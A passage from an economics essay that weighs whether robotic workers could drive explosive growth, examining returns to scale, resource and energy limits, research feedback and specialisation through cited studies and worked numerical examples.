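Some types of robots are already growing in number faster than in any of these models. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated robot production in 2025 and its recent growth.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of annual production |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
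| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |

Extending the humanoid trend to 2031 would give about 75 million humanoid robots, but Denain and Rivière warn against doing so. The trend starts from a tiny base, and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing because the machines can't yet do much useful work.

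Growth from a tiny base is also a poor guide to how fast an economy could copy itself, because a small industry can grow by drawing resources from the rest of the economy. If the owners of a thousand machines assign one to making robots this year, two next year and four the year after, robot output doubles every year even if the total number of machines never grows. At $100,000 each, the humanoids made in 2025 were worth $1.6 billion, less than a hundredth of 1% of American GDP. Their makers can double output by buying more motors, steel and electricity, with little effect on the wider economy. An economy that copies itself has no larger economy to buy from, so its steelworks and power stations have to double as well. The same objection applies to solar panels, smartphones and electric cars, which Forethought cites as precedents because each has doubled about every two years.

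Production figures are more useful for judging how quickly robot-making could expand at first. New factories take 6 to 9 months to build in China at best, and more than two years in most Western countries. Humanoids also need precision gearboxes, and the world makes enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière think production could plausibly reach 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 if demand surged at the end of 2027. They assume that people still run the factories, and they mostly leave out the effect of robots building robots. Binder finds their figures broadly consistent with his simulation, in which the number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year. This supports his simulated early build-out, when robot-makers can still draw on the rest of the economy, but not his later doublings.

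### What fixed recipes assume

In the two-industry economy, growth stays at 40% because a tonne of materials occupies half a machine whether the economy has 100 machines or 100 million. Binder's calculation likewise fixes what each industry needs per unit of output, so doubling every input doubles output by construction. His results therefore show how fast an economy would grow if returns to scale were constant, but they are not evidence that returns are constant.

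The 2017 tables can't be used to test the premise, because they describe each industry at only one size. Suppose a tenfold expansion forced miners to use poorer ore, so that producing a tonne of materials occupied a whole machine instead of half of one. Growth in the two-industry economy would fall from 40% to 23%. If mass production instead let machine-builders produce the same output with half as many machines, growth would rise to 57%. The table from before the expansion would be the same in both cases.

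The inputs needed per unit of output could change as production grows. Ores and building sites could get worse or run short, but Binder's capital figures cover equipment and structures, not land, so his modeled economy never runs out of sites. The tables also record average inputs, while expansion depends on the inputs needed for the next unit. Binder spreads $4.9 trillion of roads across industries according to how much transport they use, so doubling output requires doubling the roads. If existing roads have spare capacity, the next factory would need less new road than this assumes.

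Binder acknowledges that assuming fixed recipes leaves out the savings from larger-scale production and the rising cost of raw materials. He considers the estimate conservative overall. He argues that mining is only about 1% of output, so even large cost increases there would slow growth only a little.

Forethought tries to estimate the savings. In various industries, costs halve after one to ten doublings of production, and Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to double in number one to five times before their growth rate doubles. When they extrapolate from fewer than 100,000 humanoids to 100 trillion, the number they think 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power, the doubling time shrinks to days or hours. But that is about 30 doublings, and that many are possible only because so few humanoids exist now. If costs halve every three doublings, robots become about a thousand times cheaper.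 Factories and power stations already exist in large numbers, and expanding them a thousandfold would take only ten doublings and make them about ten times cheaper. Davidson and Hadshar accept that such capital could hold growth back.

Computer chips could be another exception. A reader of Binder's first part objected that chip-making is so complex and slow to expand that it might become the main bottleneck. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital required and that starting more production at once can make up for long lead times. He added that he hadn't studied this in detail and that a bottleneck could be hidden inside one of his broader industries. His answer works if money can buy a faster expansion of chip-making, which the reader doubted.

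Recipes also change with prices. This is compatible with constant returns because the gains would be available to an economy of any size. In the third part, Binder lets production adapt to very cheap labour and very scarce capital. Firms give up offices, buy cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and use more robotic workers with less machinery each. Industries can also return to methods from as early as 1947, when production used more labour and less capital. His central estimate rises to between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

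The older tables show that the free-labour rate has more than halved over seven decades, during which the American economy grew several times larger. The fall could reflect decreasing returns to scale, but Binder attributes it to firms replacing workers with machinery, which saves labour but requires more capital per unit of output. That explanation is at least as good, and the tables can't distinguish between the two. Comparing countries is slightly more informative. New Zealand's economy is about a hundredth the size of America's, yet its rate is 0.64 against America's 0.54 in the same set of tables. Large economies therefore have no obvious advantage, though New Zealand buys much of its machinery from factories that serve the whole world.

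### Physical output and GDP

Binder's rates are for physical output (tonnes of steel, kilowatt-hours and machines), and he does not convert them into GDP. On the von Neumann path every industry grows at the same rate, so the distinction hardly matters. When industries grow at different rates, statisticians have to weight them by price. Goods that machines make in huge quantities would become very cheap, so each unit would add little to GDP.

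A hypothetical economy spends half its income on manufactured goods and half on services that people still provide. Manufactured output doubles every year, while services don't grow. If each doubling cuts the price of manufactured goods by three-quarters, it also halves spending on them. After five doublings the economy makes 32 times as many goods, but they account for only 3% of spending, so the next doubling adds about 3% to GDP.

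If the price fell by only half, manufactured goods would keep their half of spending, and each doubling would raise GDP by 40% or more. The effect on GDP therefore depends on what people want to buy as goods become cheaper, which can't be learned from production recipes. Binder prefers physical output partly because military strength depends on how many weapons a country can build, whatever they cost.

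## The case for decreasing returns: land, energy and minerals

Binder leaves land out of the recipes and assumes that the thousandth mine is as good as the first. Those who expect decreasing returns object that investment cannot add land, ore or oil to the Earth. In the formula Y = A·L^a·K^b·W^c, where the quantity of land W is fixed and the exponents sum to 1, labour L and capital K together have a scale elasticity of 1 − c. Under competition, c is also land's share of income.

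If c is 0.05, an economy with an output of 100 pays 5 in land rent. When its workers and machines double, output rises to 193 and rent to 9.7. Because the amount of land is fixed, rent per hectare also nearly doubles.

This link between land's share and returns to scale holds for other production functions too. If returns to all inputs together are constant, the inputs' elasticities add up to 1, and under competition each elasticity equals that input's share of income. The scale elasticity of labour and capital, γ, is therefore always 1 minus land's current share. Forecasting γ also requires estimating how land's share would change as the rest of the economy grew.

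### What natural resources earn now

Trammell and Korinek's figure of less than 5% covers all natural resources in the present economy, but the share is much higher in some countries. Weil and Wilde, in *How Relevant is Malthus for Economic Development Today?*, put it at 30% in many developing countries. One of their two measures adds mineral and energy rents to a third of the value added in farming, because they assume land earns a third of farm income. With a share of 30%, γ is 0.7, and doubling labour and capital would multiply output by only about 1.6.

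Estimates of farmland's importance within farming itself vary widely.

| Farming in | What the figure measures | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa; East Asia and the Pacific | Land rent as a share of crop value | 0.57 |
| South Asia; Latin America and the Caribbean | Land rent as a share of crop value | 0.37 |
| Britain in 1850 | Land's exponent in a Cobb-Douglas function | 0.45 |
| Temperate areas | Percentage rise in output from 1% more land | 0.285 |
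| The tropics | Percentage rise in output from 1% more land | 0.126 |

Weil and Wilde collected the first three figures from the World Bank and from a study by the economist Nancy Stokey. The last two come from *The Role of Land in Temperate and Tropical Agriculture*. The two sets of figures disagree most about poor, hot countries, where the World Bank finds some of the highest rents and *The Role of Land* finds the lowest elasticity. The World Bank calculates rent by subtracting other costs, including the farmers' own labour, from a crop's value, so any cost it misses counts as rent.

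The disagreement hardly matters for a rich country. If farming makes up 1% of GDP and land earns a third of that, farmland's share of national income is about 0.3%. Urban land probably earns much more, but neither of Weil and Wilde's measures includes it. If housing accounts for a tenth of GDP and land makes up a third of housing's value, residential land earns over 3% of national income, ten times as much as farmland.

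High urban rents are not clearly evidence that land would limit an economy of robotic workers. People pay them partly to live near other people and partly because planning rules limit building. An automated steelworks could operate on cheap, remote land. The land such an economy would need most, for mines, factories and power, earns little rent now.

Income shares also miss resources that nobody pays for, and Weil and Wilde note that environmental services often earn no income. If factories depend on a river to carry away their waste, the river belongs in the production function even though its income share is zero, and the true γ is lower than the value calculated from income shares.

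### Why land's share could rise

The Cobb-Douglas function assumes that land's share never changes, because its elasticity of substitution is exactly 1. If the elasticity between land and everything else is below 1, rents grow faster than output as land becomes scarcer, and land's share rises. A more general function allows for this. When labour and capital become N times as large, it multiplies output by:

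[(1 − s)·N^ρ + s]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here s is land's present share and σ is the elasticity of substitution. Suppose that s is 0.05 and σ is 0.5. Then ρ is −1 and the formula simplifies to 1 ÷ (0.95/N + 0.05). After a tenfold expansion of labour and capital, output is 1 ÷ (0.095 + 0.05), or 6.9 times its present level. Land earns 0.05 ÷ 0.145, or 34%, of that output, so γ has fallen from 0.95 to 0.66. Output can never exceed 1 ÷ 0.05, or 20 times its present level, however many workers and machines the economy adds.

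The next table compares different elasticities, starting from the same 5% share.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output after a 10-fold expansion | Output after a 1,000-fold expansion | Land's share after a 1,000-fold expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 20 | 98% |
| 0.66 | 8.1 | 145 | 65% |
| 1 | 8.9 | 708 | 5% |
| 2 | 9.3 | 906 | 0.2% |

The four economies look fairly similar after a tenfold expansion, but after a thousandfold expansion the largest produces 46 times as much as the smallest. If the stock of workers and machines initially grows by 30% a year and nothing wears out, an elasticity of 0.5 slows its growth to 21% after a tenfold expansion and to 0.6% after a thousandfold one. A share of 5% today is therefore a poor guide to the effect of the tenth doubling.

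Some estimates of the elasticity are well above 1. Weil and Wilde cite a value of 2.02 that William Nordhaus and James Tobin estimated for the United States between 1909 and 1958. They also make their own estimates from about 50 countries, where richer countries get a smaller share of their income from natural resources. If those countries are richer because they have more machines, skills and technology for the same land, the falling share implies an elasticity above 1. Four of their six estimates lie between 1.7 and 2.6. The other two, −13.4 and 11.5, are almost uninformative because their standard errors are 42 and 27. Weil and Wilde settle on a value of about 2, and calculate that a country that gets 30% of its income from natural resources would be 26% richer per person with half as many people.

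Comparisons between countries probably overstate how easily the whole world could replace land. A rich country with little farmland can import its food, so its low resource share partly reflects its use of other countries' land. Weil and Wilde treat Nigeria's oil as a case of infinite elasticity, because Nigeria would produce about as much oil with half or twice its population. This works because Nigeria can sell its oil abroad, which the world as a whole cannot do. They leave open whether the world as a whole suffers from crowding even if single countries do not.

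Evidence from a poorer and more isolated economy suggests the opposite. Wilde (2013), in *How Substitutable are Fixed Factors in Production?*, used the timing of plagues in pre-industrial England, which changed the number of workers but not the amount of land, and found an elasticity of substitution significantly below 1. This fits a farming economy with few alternatives to land, but it doesn't show how easily modern industry could economise on building sites or ore.

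*Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* also argues from history that resources are easier to replace than they look. Productivity has grown while resource prices have stayed stable, which the paper takes as evidence that people can use scarce inputs much more efficiently or switch to others. But technology was improving throughout that period, so we can't tell how much of this was substitution at a given level of technology and how much was invention. Nobody has measured the elasticity of substitution that matters most here, between natural resources and everything else in a world economy many times larger than today's, so I would not rely on a value of 1 or more.

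### England before and after coal

Pre-industrial England illustrates decreasing returns in an economy that depends heavily on land. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) compares the real wages of unskilled building workers with the size of the population from 1250 to the 1860s. Between 1300 and 1450, repeated plagues halved the population and wages rose substantially. Wages then fell as the population recovered, and by 1630 both were almost exactly at their 1300 levels. If technology had improved much in the meantime, the same number of people would have earned more, so Bouscasse and colleagues conclude that productivity did not grow before 1600.

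The Black Death, which reached England in 1348, provides the cleanest measurement of how population affects wages because it killed people for reasons unrelated to wages. Bouscasse and colleagues compare the 1340s with the 1360s, skipping the 1350s because a law of 1351 tried to hold wages at their old level. They find that wages rose by about 0.7% for each 1% fall in the population, so halving the population would raise wages by about 60%.

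In a Cobb-Douglas economy with only land and labour, that figure is also land's exponent, so γ would be 0.3. But if land is hard to replace, a smaller land share can produce the same change in wages. Bouscasse and colleagues show that the share is then the elasticity of substitution times 0.7. With an elasticity of 0.66, which they take from other research, land's share is 0.46 and γ is 0.54. Doubling the workforce would have raised output by 23% in the first case and 41% in the second, far below the 100% implied by constant returns.

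This is one event in one country, and the plague changed more than the amount of land per worker. *The plague, the skill-premium, and the road to modern economic growth* (Jensen and Luo, 2024) reports that the extra pay skilled workers earned fell by half within 50 years. Unskilled wages must therefore have risen faster than average wages, which would make the figure of 0.7 too high. The bias is probably modest, since Bouscasse and colleagues find that craftsmen's wages followed a similar path, and a model fitted to the whole period gives an estimate similar to the one from the Black Death alone.

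Land lost most of its importance in England when coal became the main source of energy. In 1560, draught animals, human muscle and firewood supplied 88% of the energy used in England and Wales, and all three needed land to grow fodder, food or trees. By 1850, coal supplied 92%, and total energy use was 28 times as high, while energy from all other sources had grown only 2.5-fold. Bouscasse and colleagues infer that land's exponent in the production function was falling fast after 1760, because land rents rose modestly while labour and capital grew enormously. They attribute much of the faster output growth of the Industrial Revolution to this fall, and less to faster productivity growth.

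England's escape shows that a low γ need not last, but the escape required steam engines and a new fuel. The simple robotic-worker argument holds technology fixed, and England had spent more than three centuries returning to where it started when its technology was fixed. Solar power would also tie energy to land again, although a solar panel captures far more energy per hectare than a forest does.

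Robotic workers would enlarge the workforce much as population growth did in medieval England, so returns to scale also affect whether full automation lowers wages. Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI, and Trammell agree on the mechanism. If robots are perfect substitutes for people and returns are constant, adding robots and machines in proportion leaves wages unchanged, because each worker has as much equipment as before. If returns are decreasing, each worker has fewer natural resources to work with, and wages fall. With a 5% land share and an elasticity of 0.5, a tenfold expansion would cut wages by just over half. Barnett expects new technology to support wages for a while, but scarcity to lower them eventually. He puts the chance that human wages fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. Trammell is less inclined to predict a fall because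 he thinks returns are roughly constant near present conditions. He adds that wages can fall even under constant returns if technology mainly improves machines that work without people.

### Ores, oil and electricity

*The AI Industrial Explosion* examines particular resources, rather than summarising scarcity in one number as income shares do. Binder starts from his round-the-clock growth rate of 0.79 a year and then increases the capital that mines and wells need for each unit they extract.

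| Capital needed per unit extracted | All extraction | Oil and gas only | Copper, nickel, lead and zinc only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as much | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| 5 times as much | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| 10 times as much | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| 20 times as much | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.75 |

At a rate of 0.32, the economy doubles in 2.2 years instead of about 11 months. Oil and gas cause most of the slowdown because they use far more capital than any other kind of mining.

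Copper is the most important constraint among the metals. The ore that miners dig has fallen from about 2% copper in 1900 to about 0.5% today. Halving the grade means processing twice as much rock for the same metal, so Binder assumes that the capital needed also doubles. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the size of the economy would require mining about as much again, some 800 million tonnes. He estimates that this would lower the grade to 0.37% and require 1.4 times as much capital per tonne as today. For an economy ten times the size, he estimates a grade of 0.15% and 3.3 times as much capital per tonne as today.

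Iron is much less of a problem, since a tenfold expansion raises the capital needed per tonne by only 40%. Binder concludes that poorer ores would lower the growth rate by about 0.02 over the first several doublings. If those doublings make the economy ten times as large, this corresponds to a γ of about 0.99 under the N^(γ−1) rule.

That figure may be slightly too high, because the calculation raises only the capital that mines need. Poorer ore also takes more energy. In Chile, the average grade at copper mines fell by a quarter between 2003 and 2013, while their energy use rose by 46%. On the other hand, Binder's fixed recipes prevent manufacturers from switching to cheaper materials. For example, aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses, with cables that are thicker but weigh half as much.

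The estimate for the first tenfold expansion can't simply be extended to the next. A tenfold economy would need more than 5 billion tonnes of copper in total, and geologists estimate the world's entire resources, including undiscovered deposits, at 5 to 6 billion. Below a grade of about 0.1%, the copper is held in the crystals of ordinary rock, and extracting it takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Further growth would therefore depend on replacing copper with aluminium. Some rarer metals would become hard to supply sooner. Dysprosium, which helps strong magnets work at high temperatures, would need about seven times as much capital per tonne in a tenfold economy, and magnets without rare earths are much weaker.

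Oil would run short first. People have already extracted about half of all recoverable oil, and around 1,500 billion barrels remain. Binder estimates that building a second capital stock as large as today's would take 700 billion to 1,000 billion barrels, including the fuel burned while building it. An economy five times as large would need 2,500 billion to 3,500 billion barrels, which is more than remains. Natural gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times its current size. Coal could support far more growth, but burning that much would be catastrophic for the climate.

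The economy would therefore have to run on electricity from other sources. Binder replaces all fossil fuels in his model with one source at a time, using projected costs for 2030. The growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.50 with nuclear power and to 0.45 with solar power and four-hour batteries. At these lower rates, the economy doubles about every year and a half. At 2023 costs, the rate is 0.48 with nuclear power and 0.37 with solar power and batteries. He leaves out the cost of new transmission lines, but a real grid would mix several sources and might need fewer batteries than one running on solar power alone.

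These results fit poorly with his headline estimate. In his summary, Binder simply doubles the capital needed for extraction to allow for costlier mining and the switch to renewable energy, which lowers growth only to 0.70 a year. Delays then lower it to 0.59. If delays affect an economy running on solar power and batteries in the same way, it would grow at about 0.40 and double every 1.7 years instead of every 1.2. His broader conclusion still holds, because even 0.40 is more than ten times the usual growth rate of a rich country.

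Replacing oil also differs from decreasing returns in the strict sense, because it raises the cost of producing energy only once. The thousandth solar farm needs about the same panels and batteries as the first, for as long as materials and good sites last, so the growth rate drops to a lower level and then holds steady. Falling ore grades, by contrast, reduce the growth rate a little more with each doubling.

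### How much room is left

Erdil and Besiroglu accept that resource limits must stop growth eventually, and ask whether those limits would take effect soon enough to prevent growth of 30% a year. They calculate that the Earth receives about a thousand times as much solar power as people use. Cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the planet's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. They conclude that output could grow at least 100-fold even without more efficient use of land or energy, and that this leaves enough room for explosive growth if the transition to full automation takes 20 years or less.

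The figures leave slightly less room for growth than that. A 100-fold increase spread evenly over 20 years is growth of 26% a year, though growth could still pass 30% in some of those years. Their own land figures allow only a 67-fold increase, which an economy growing by 30% a year would reach in 16 years. A more serious problem is that land becomes expensive long before it runs out. Much of the habitable land without buildings on it is farmland or forest, so anyone building a solar farm or factory would have to outbid people who want the land for something else.

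Their other test uses returns to scale directly. They calculate that if automated research also improves technology, growth keeps accelerating as long as γ for the accumulable inputs is above about 0.68. They believe that present values are well above this, and cite estimates for modern firms and industries. Those estimates are weaker evidence about the world as a whole, which can't buy land from others as a firm or an industry can. Today's small resource share supports the claim better.

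The margin could run out sooner than the physical room for expansion. The threshold γ of 0.68 corresponds to a resource share of 32%. Starting from 5%, the share would reach that level after a 9-fold expansion if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, and after a 70-fold expansion if it is 0.66. With an elasticity of 1 or more, the share would never reach it. Medieval England, with a land share of about 46%, was past the threshold.

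Erdil and Besiroglu also use history to estimate the risk of a new bottleneck. They count only one, the slowdown in population growth, since the agricultural era, while growth rates have increased about 30-fold. A simple statistical rule gives a 40% chance that another bottleneck will appear before growth speeds up tenfold. They think the true chance is substantially lower, and judge it "unlikely" that fixed inputs would block explosive growth. Their judgment seems reasonable for a burst of growth lasting several years. With an elasticity of 0.5 and no depreciation, an economy that began growing by 30% a year would take about eight years to expand ninefold. By then, its growth rate would have fallen by nearly a third unless technology had improved.

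## The case for increasing returns: ideas and specialisation

An economy of robotic workers would probably improve its technology as it grew, because some of those workers could do research. A larger economy could also divide its work more finely, which raises output even without new inventions. Either effect could offset the limits imposed by scarce land and ore, and if the two are strong enough, growth would speed up rather than hold steady.

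### Ideas as shared inputs

The replication argument relies on the fact that any number of factories can use the same design at once. *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) builds a theory of growth on this property, which economists call nonrivalry. Doubling 100 workers and 100 machines raises output from 100 to 200 with no new designs. If some of the extra workers do research and improve technology by 10%, output rises to 220.

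Nonrivalry also changes who gets paid. Under constant returns and competition, payments for labour and machines use up all output and leave nothing for inventors. Romer concluded that firms will pay for research only if they can charge a markup, so his model has monopolistic competition instead of perfect competition.

### When growth accelerates

Erdil and Besiroglu combine research and production in a simple model:

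Y = A·K^β

K is the stock of everything that investment can build, including robotic workers, so β is the scale elasticity γ under another name. Technology, A, improves according to a second rule, in which R is the amount spent on research:

growth rate of A = constant × R^λ ÷ A^φ

The exponent λ measures how strongly research effort affects the rate of progress. If λ is 1, doubling research effort doubles the rate of progress. If λ is below 1, doubling it has a smaller effect because researchers partly duplicate or delay each other's work. The exponent φ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If φ is positive, a fixed research effort produces less progress as technology advances.

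If research spending doubles, technology can be 2^(λ/φ) times as advanced and still improve at the same rate. Erdil and Besiroglu put λ/φ at about 0.32 for the American economy, a figure they take from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors. Each doubling of research spending therefore allows technology to be about 25% more advanced without slowing its rate of improvement.

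If the capital stock doubles as well, output rises by a factor of 2^β from the extra capital and 2^(λ/φ) from the better technology, or 2^(λ/φ + β) in all. The sum of the exponents therefore plays the part that γ plays when technology is fixed. Growth stays steady if the sum is exactly 1, and it accelerates if:

λ/φ + β > 1

With λ/φ at 0.32, growth does not accelerate if β is below 0.68. The table compares growth with and without research for several values of β, assuming that λ is 1 and nothing wears out. The last column also assumes that technology has had time to catch up with research spending.

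| β | Growth rate after output rises 1,000-fold, with fixed technology | The same, with research |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unchanged | 5.3 times as high |
| 0.95 | 0.70 times as high | 4.3 times as high |
| 0.8 | 0.18 times as high | 2.1 times as high |
| 0.68 | 0.04 times as high | Unchanged |
| 0.6 | 0.01 times as high | 0.55 times as high |

On this view, constant returns in production is a cautious assumption for anyone predicting a takeoff, because it leaves out the contribution of new ideas. Mildly decreasing returns need not prevent a takeoff either. With a β of 0.8, growth slows sharply if technology is fixed, but accelerates if research responds as it does in the model.

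Automating research is not always enough to make growth accelerate. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy that automates research but still needs people for production. Growth in that economy can accelerate without a rising population only if λ/φ is above 1. If λ/φ is a third, automating research raises the long-run growth rate of technology only from a third of the population growth rate to half of it.

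Partial automation may sometimes be enough for explosive growth. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, give an example in which growth explodes when machines do half the tasks in production and half the tasks in research. (Jones notes in a corrected copy that one step in the printed proof is wrong, and credits Trammell with a correct one.) The example depends on Cobb-Douglas functions and on ideas getting harder to find only slowly. With Bloom's ratio, machines doing half of research would contribute 0.16 and machines doing half of production 0.5, and the total of 0.66 is too low for explosive growth.

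The model also assumes that ideas multiply the output of every machine and worker. Erdil and Besiroglu derive a more general condition that covers economies where ideas and machines must grow in fixed proportion. With constant returns to machines, such an economy needs a λ/φ above 0.5, so 0.32 would be too low.

Even where the condition holds, ideas would add little at first. Suppose technology now improves by 1% a year, λ is 1, and research spending starts to grow by 30% a year along with the economy. Technological progress would eventually reach nearly 9% a year, but it would take more than seven years to reach 4%, and by that point the economy would already be almost seven times as large. The first few doublings would therefore depend on constant or nearly constant returns in production. Progress could speed up sooner if investors moved resources into research early. Trammell and Korinek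 point out that information-processing equipment accounts for less than 2% of American GDP, which leaves plenty of room to expand automated research.

### How fast ideas get harder to find

Estimates of λ/φ come from comparing the growth of technology with the growth of research effort. A ratio of 0.32 means that research effort has to grow by about 3% a year for technology to improve by 1% a year. The estimates vary widely, partly because they cover different kinds of technology.

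| Estimate | λ/φ |
|---|---|
| American economy (Bloom and co-authors, 2020) | 0.32 |
| Allowing for a fall in researchers' average ability (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) | 0.6 |
| Values from two reviews of many studies (Neves and Sequeira, 2018 and 2020) | 1 |
| Efficiency of AI software (Eth and Davidson, 2025) | Above 1 |
| Semiconductors | About 5 |

Ekerdt and Wu's figure is higher because they argue that the average researcher became less able as a larger share of people went into research. Research effort, adjusted for ability, therefore grew more slowly than the number of researchers. Trammell and Korinek note that AI would avoid this problem, since a laboratory could run many copies of its best system.

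The value of 1 follows from Erdil and Besiroglu's appendix on population growth, which sets both λ and φ to 0.2. It is about three times the ratio of 0.32 in their main argument, and with it growth would accelerate for any β above zero. Their choice of 0.32 is therefore cautious by the standard of their own sources.

The figures for software and semiconductors are weaker evidence about the whole economy. Under Moore's Law, chip efficiency doubled about every 18 months, while the research workforce grew only a fifth as fast as chip efficiency, which gives the ratio of 5. But chip-makers also benefited from advances in other industries, and if those advances account for part of the improvement in chips, the true ratio is lower. An economy also needs better mines, buildings and power stations, where progress may be much slower.

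The ratio could also be too high for the future. Aghion and colleagues distinguish two reasons why ideas get harder to find. One is that researchers have to learn more before they reach the frontier, which might not hold back an AI system that can absorb far more knowledge than a person. The other is that people find the easiest ideas first. Better researchers cannot change that, because the difficulty of the remaining ideas does not depend on who looks for them. Trammell and Korinek add that if the number of possible technologies is finite, φ must eventually rise without limit.

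In the model, growth can still accelerate even if the estimate is fairly far off. If land takes 5% of income and β is 0.95, growth accelerates as long as λ/φ exceeds 0.05, less than a sixth of Bloom's figure of 0.32. If β is 0.8, the ratio has to exceed 0.2, so a modest fall from Bloom's figure would end the acceleration. Erdil and Besiroglu admit that there is little evidence on how returns to research will change. They still think it "very unlikely" that hard research will block explosive growth, mainly because the number of robotic workers could grow very fast even if technology stood still. That argument depends on returns in production being close to constant.

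### Research that cannot be hurried

Some research takes time no matter how many researchers there are. A crop trial needs a growing season, and a test of whether a material lasts ten years may need most of that time. If each experiment depends on the result of the one before, a thousand times as many laboratories would not finish the sequence a thousand times as fast.

This problem does not show up in the ratio λ/φ. A λ of 1 with a φ of 3.1 gives the same ratio as a λ of 0.1 with a φ of 0.31, and Trammell and Korinek point out that Bloom's data cannot distinguish between such pairs. But doubling research speeds up progress by 100% with the first pair and by only 7% with the second. With constant returns in production, a 1,000-fold rise in output multiplies the growth rate by 5.3 with the first pair and by 1.7 with the second.

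In a more extreme version, technology can never improve faster than some maximum rate, and the condition on λ/φ + β no longer applies. If that maximum is 1% a year and β is exactly 1, better machines still build the next generation of machines a little faster, so a growth rate of 30% would rise to about 37% over 20 years. Growth would fall towards 20% with a β of 0.95, and towards 5% with a β of 0.8. Whether constant returns is a cautious assumption therefore depends on whether research can speed up. The exact value of β hardly matters if research can speed up, but even a small shortfall from 1 matters a great deal if it cannot.

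Trammell and Korinek suggest several ways automated research might escape the limit. Extra computing power can go into larger and better connected systems, whereas extra human researchers are separate brains that communicate slowly. Better technology could also raise the maximum rate itself, for instance through faster instruments or simulations that replace experiments, but they say we can only speculate about how much. They also suggest that research may need data from real production as well as computing power. This need would constrain an economy of robotic workers less than one that automates only research, because its factories would multiply along with its laboratories. However, more factories would not shorten an experiment that has to run for ten years.

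Incentives could also limit growth. An inventor profits from an improvement only until someone else overtakes it, so if improvements arrive very quickly, each may earn too little to repay its cost. Aghion and colleagues model innovations that need one step by machines and another by people. As the machines' step becomes instant, the private return on human research falls to zero and growth tapers off. Full automation would remove the human step, but Trammell and Korinek note that many models of this kind already treat capital as the only input to research and still don't predict explosive growth. Public funding or the larger profits available in a fast-growing market could weaken the effect.

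### Rising research effort without faster growth

The number of researchers has multiplied over about 80 years, while income per person in the leading economies has grown at a roughly constant rate. This is strong evidence against Romer's original model, in which a larger stock of skilled people makes growth permanently faster.

Erdil and Besiroglu's model still holds because φ is positive. More researchers were needed to maintain the same rate of progress, and the extra output of the twentieth century did not produce extra people. Capital's exponent is now about a third, and adding 0.32 for research gives about 0.65. The condition for accelerating growth therefore fails, even if we generously assume that machines can replace people in research. Robotic workers would raise capital's exponent to nearly 1 and leave the research figure at 0.32. One set of parameters can thus account for both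 steady growth in the past and accelerating growth after full automation.

Jones argues in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2022) that the United States cannot sustain even the steady growth of the past half-century, because rising education, a growing share of people in research and a better allocation of talent raised growth only temporarily. If he is right, growth without robotic workers could slow markedly.

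The same history also fits the view that extra researchers hardly speed up progress. If so, their numbers can rise for decades without affecting growth, and robotic researchers would make little difference either. In his report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson gives about 75% probability to the explanation in which ideas get harder to find and population growth sustains progress.

He supports this with evidence from before 1900, when more output usually meant more people and growth sped up over the centuries. The economist Michael Kremer compared five regions that had been isolated from each other for thousands of years. Their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE. The probability of such a match by chance is 1 in 120, though large populations may also have lived in places that favoured technology for other reasons. But growth during the Industrial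 Revolution sped up more suddenly than a model based on this feedback predicts, which suggests that something besides the number of people contributed.

### Finer specialisation

A larger market can raise returns above constant even when every design already exists. Suppose a workshop with general-purpose tools takes 10 hours to make a part. A dedicated production line, whose design is already known, takes 1,000 hours to set up and then 5 hours per part. If customers want 100 parts, the workshop needs 1,000 hours and the line would need 1,500, so nobody builds the line. If they want 400, the line needs 3,000 hours and the workshop would need 4,000, so the line is built, and three times the work yields four times the output. Adam Smith stated the general principle in 1776: the size of the market limits the division of labour.

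The gain from scaling up any one production line soon becomes negligible. At 100,000 parts, setup is only 0.2% of the work, so doubling output takes almost exactly twice the hours. Returns to scale remain increasing only if each expansion allows new specialised machines, suppliers or occupations.

A standard model assumes that they do. Each kind of specialised input has a fixed setup cost, so an economy twice the size can support twice as many kinds. If production otherwise has constant returns, the scale elasticity is:

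γ = ε ÷ (ε − 1)

Here ε is the elasticity of substitution between the specialised inputs. When they replace each other easily, an extra kind of input adds little. An ε of 5 gives a γ of 1.25, and an ε of 20 gives 1.05, which would exactly cancel a land share of 5%. Trammell observes that trade between similar countries raises output only modestly, which suggests a high ε and a small gain.

Specialisation would raise β itself, whereas new ideas add λ/φ to it. The two effects are hard to separate because measured gains from larger cities and countries may reflect either.

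Robotic workers could also change how much specialisation depends on scale. A human specialist spends years in training and needs a market large enough to keep them busy. Erdil and Besiroglu note that a developer can train an AI system once and use it in many jobs, which spreads the cost over every copy. A training cost of $1 billion comes to $1,000 per worker if there are a million workers, but only $10 if there are 100 million. And if a robotic worker can change occupation by loading different software, even a small economy could have every kind of expert. Much of the gain from specialised skills would then arrive with the first few million robotic workers, and further gains would come mainly from specialised equipment.

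## The view that constant returns would not be enough

The compounding argument depends on constant returns and on machines that can do every job. If some tasks still need people, and the rest of production is of little use without those tasks, an economy can have constant returns and still stop growing. Economists who hold this view accept that doubling both workers and machines would double output, but they doubt that investment can double the workers in every job.

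### An economy with a few human tasks

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide all work into many equally important tasks. People can do any of them, while machines can do only a fraction Φ. In the tasks open to it, one machine does as much as one person. If people do only what machines cannot, and technology is set to 1, output is:

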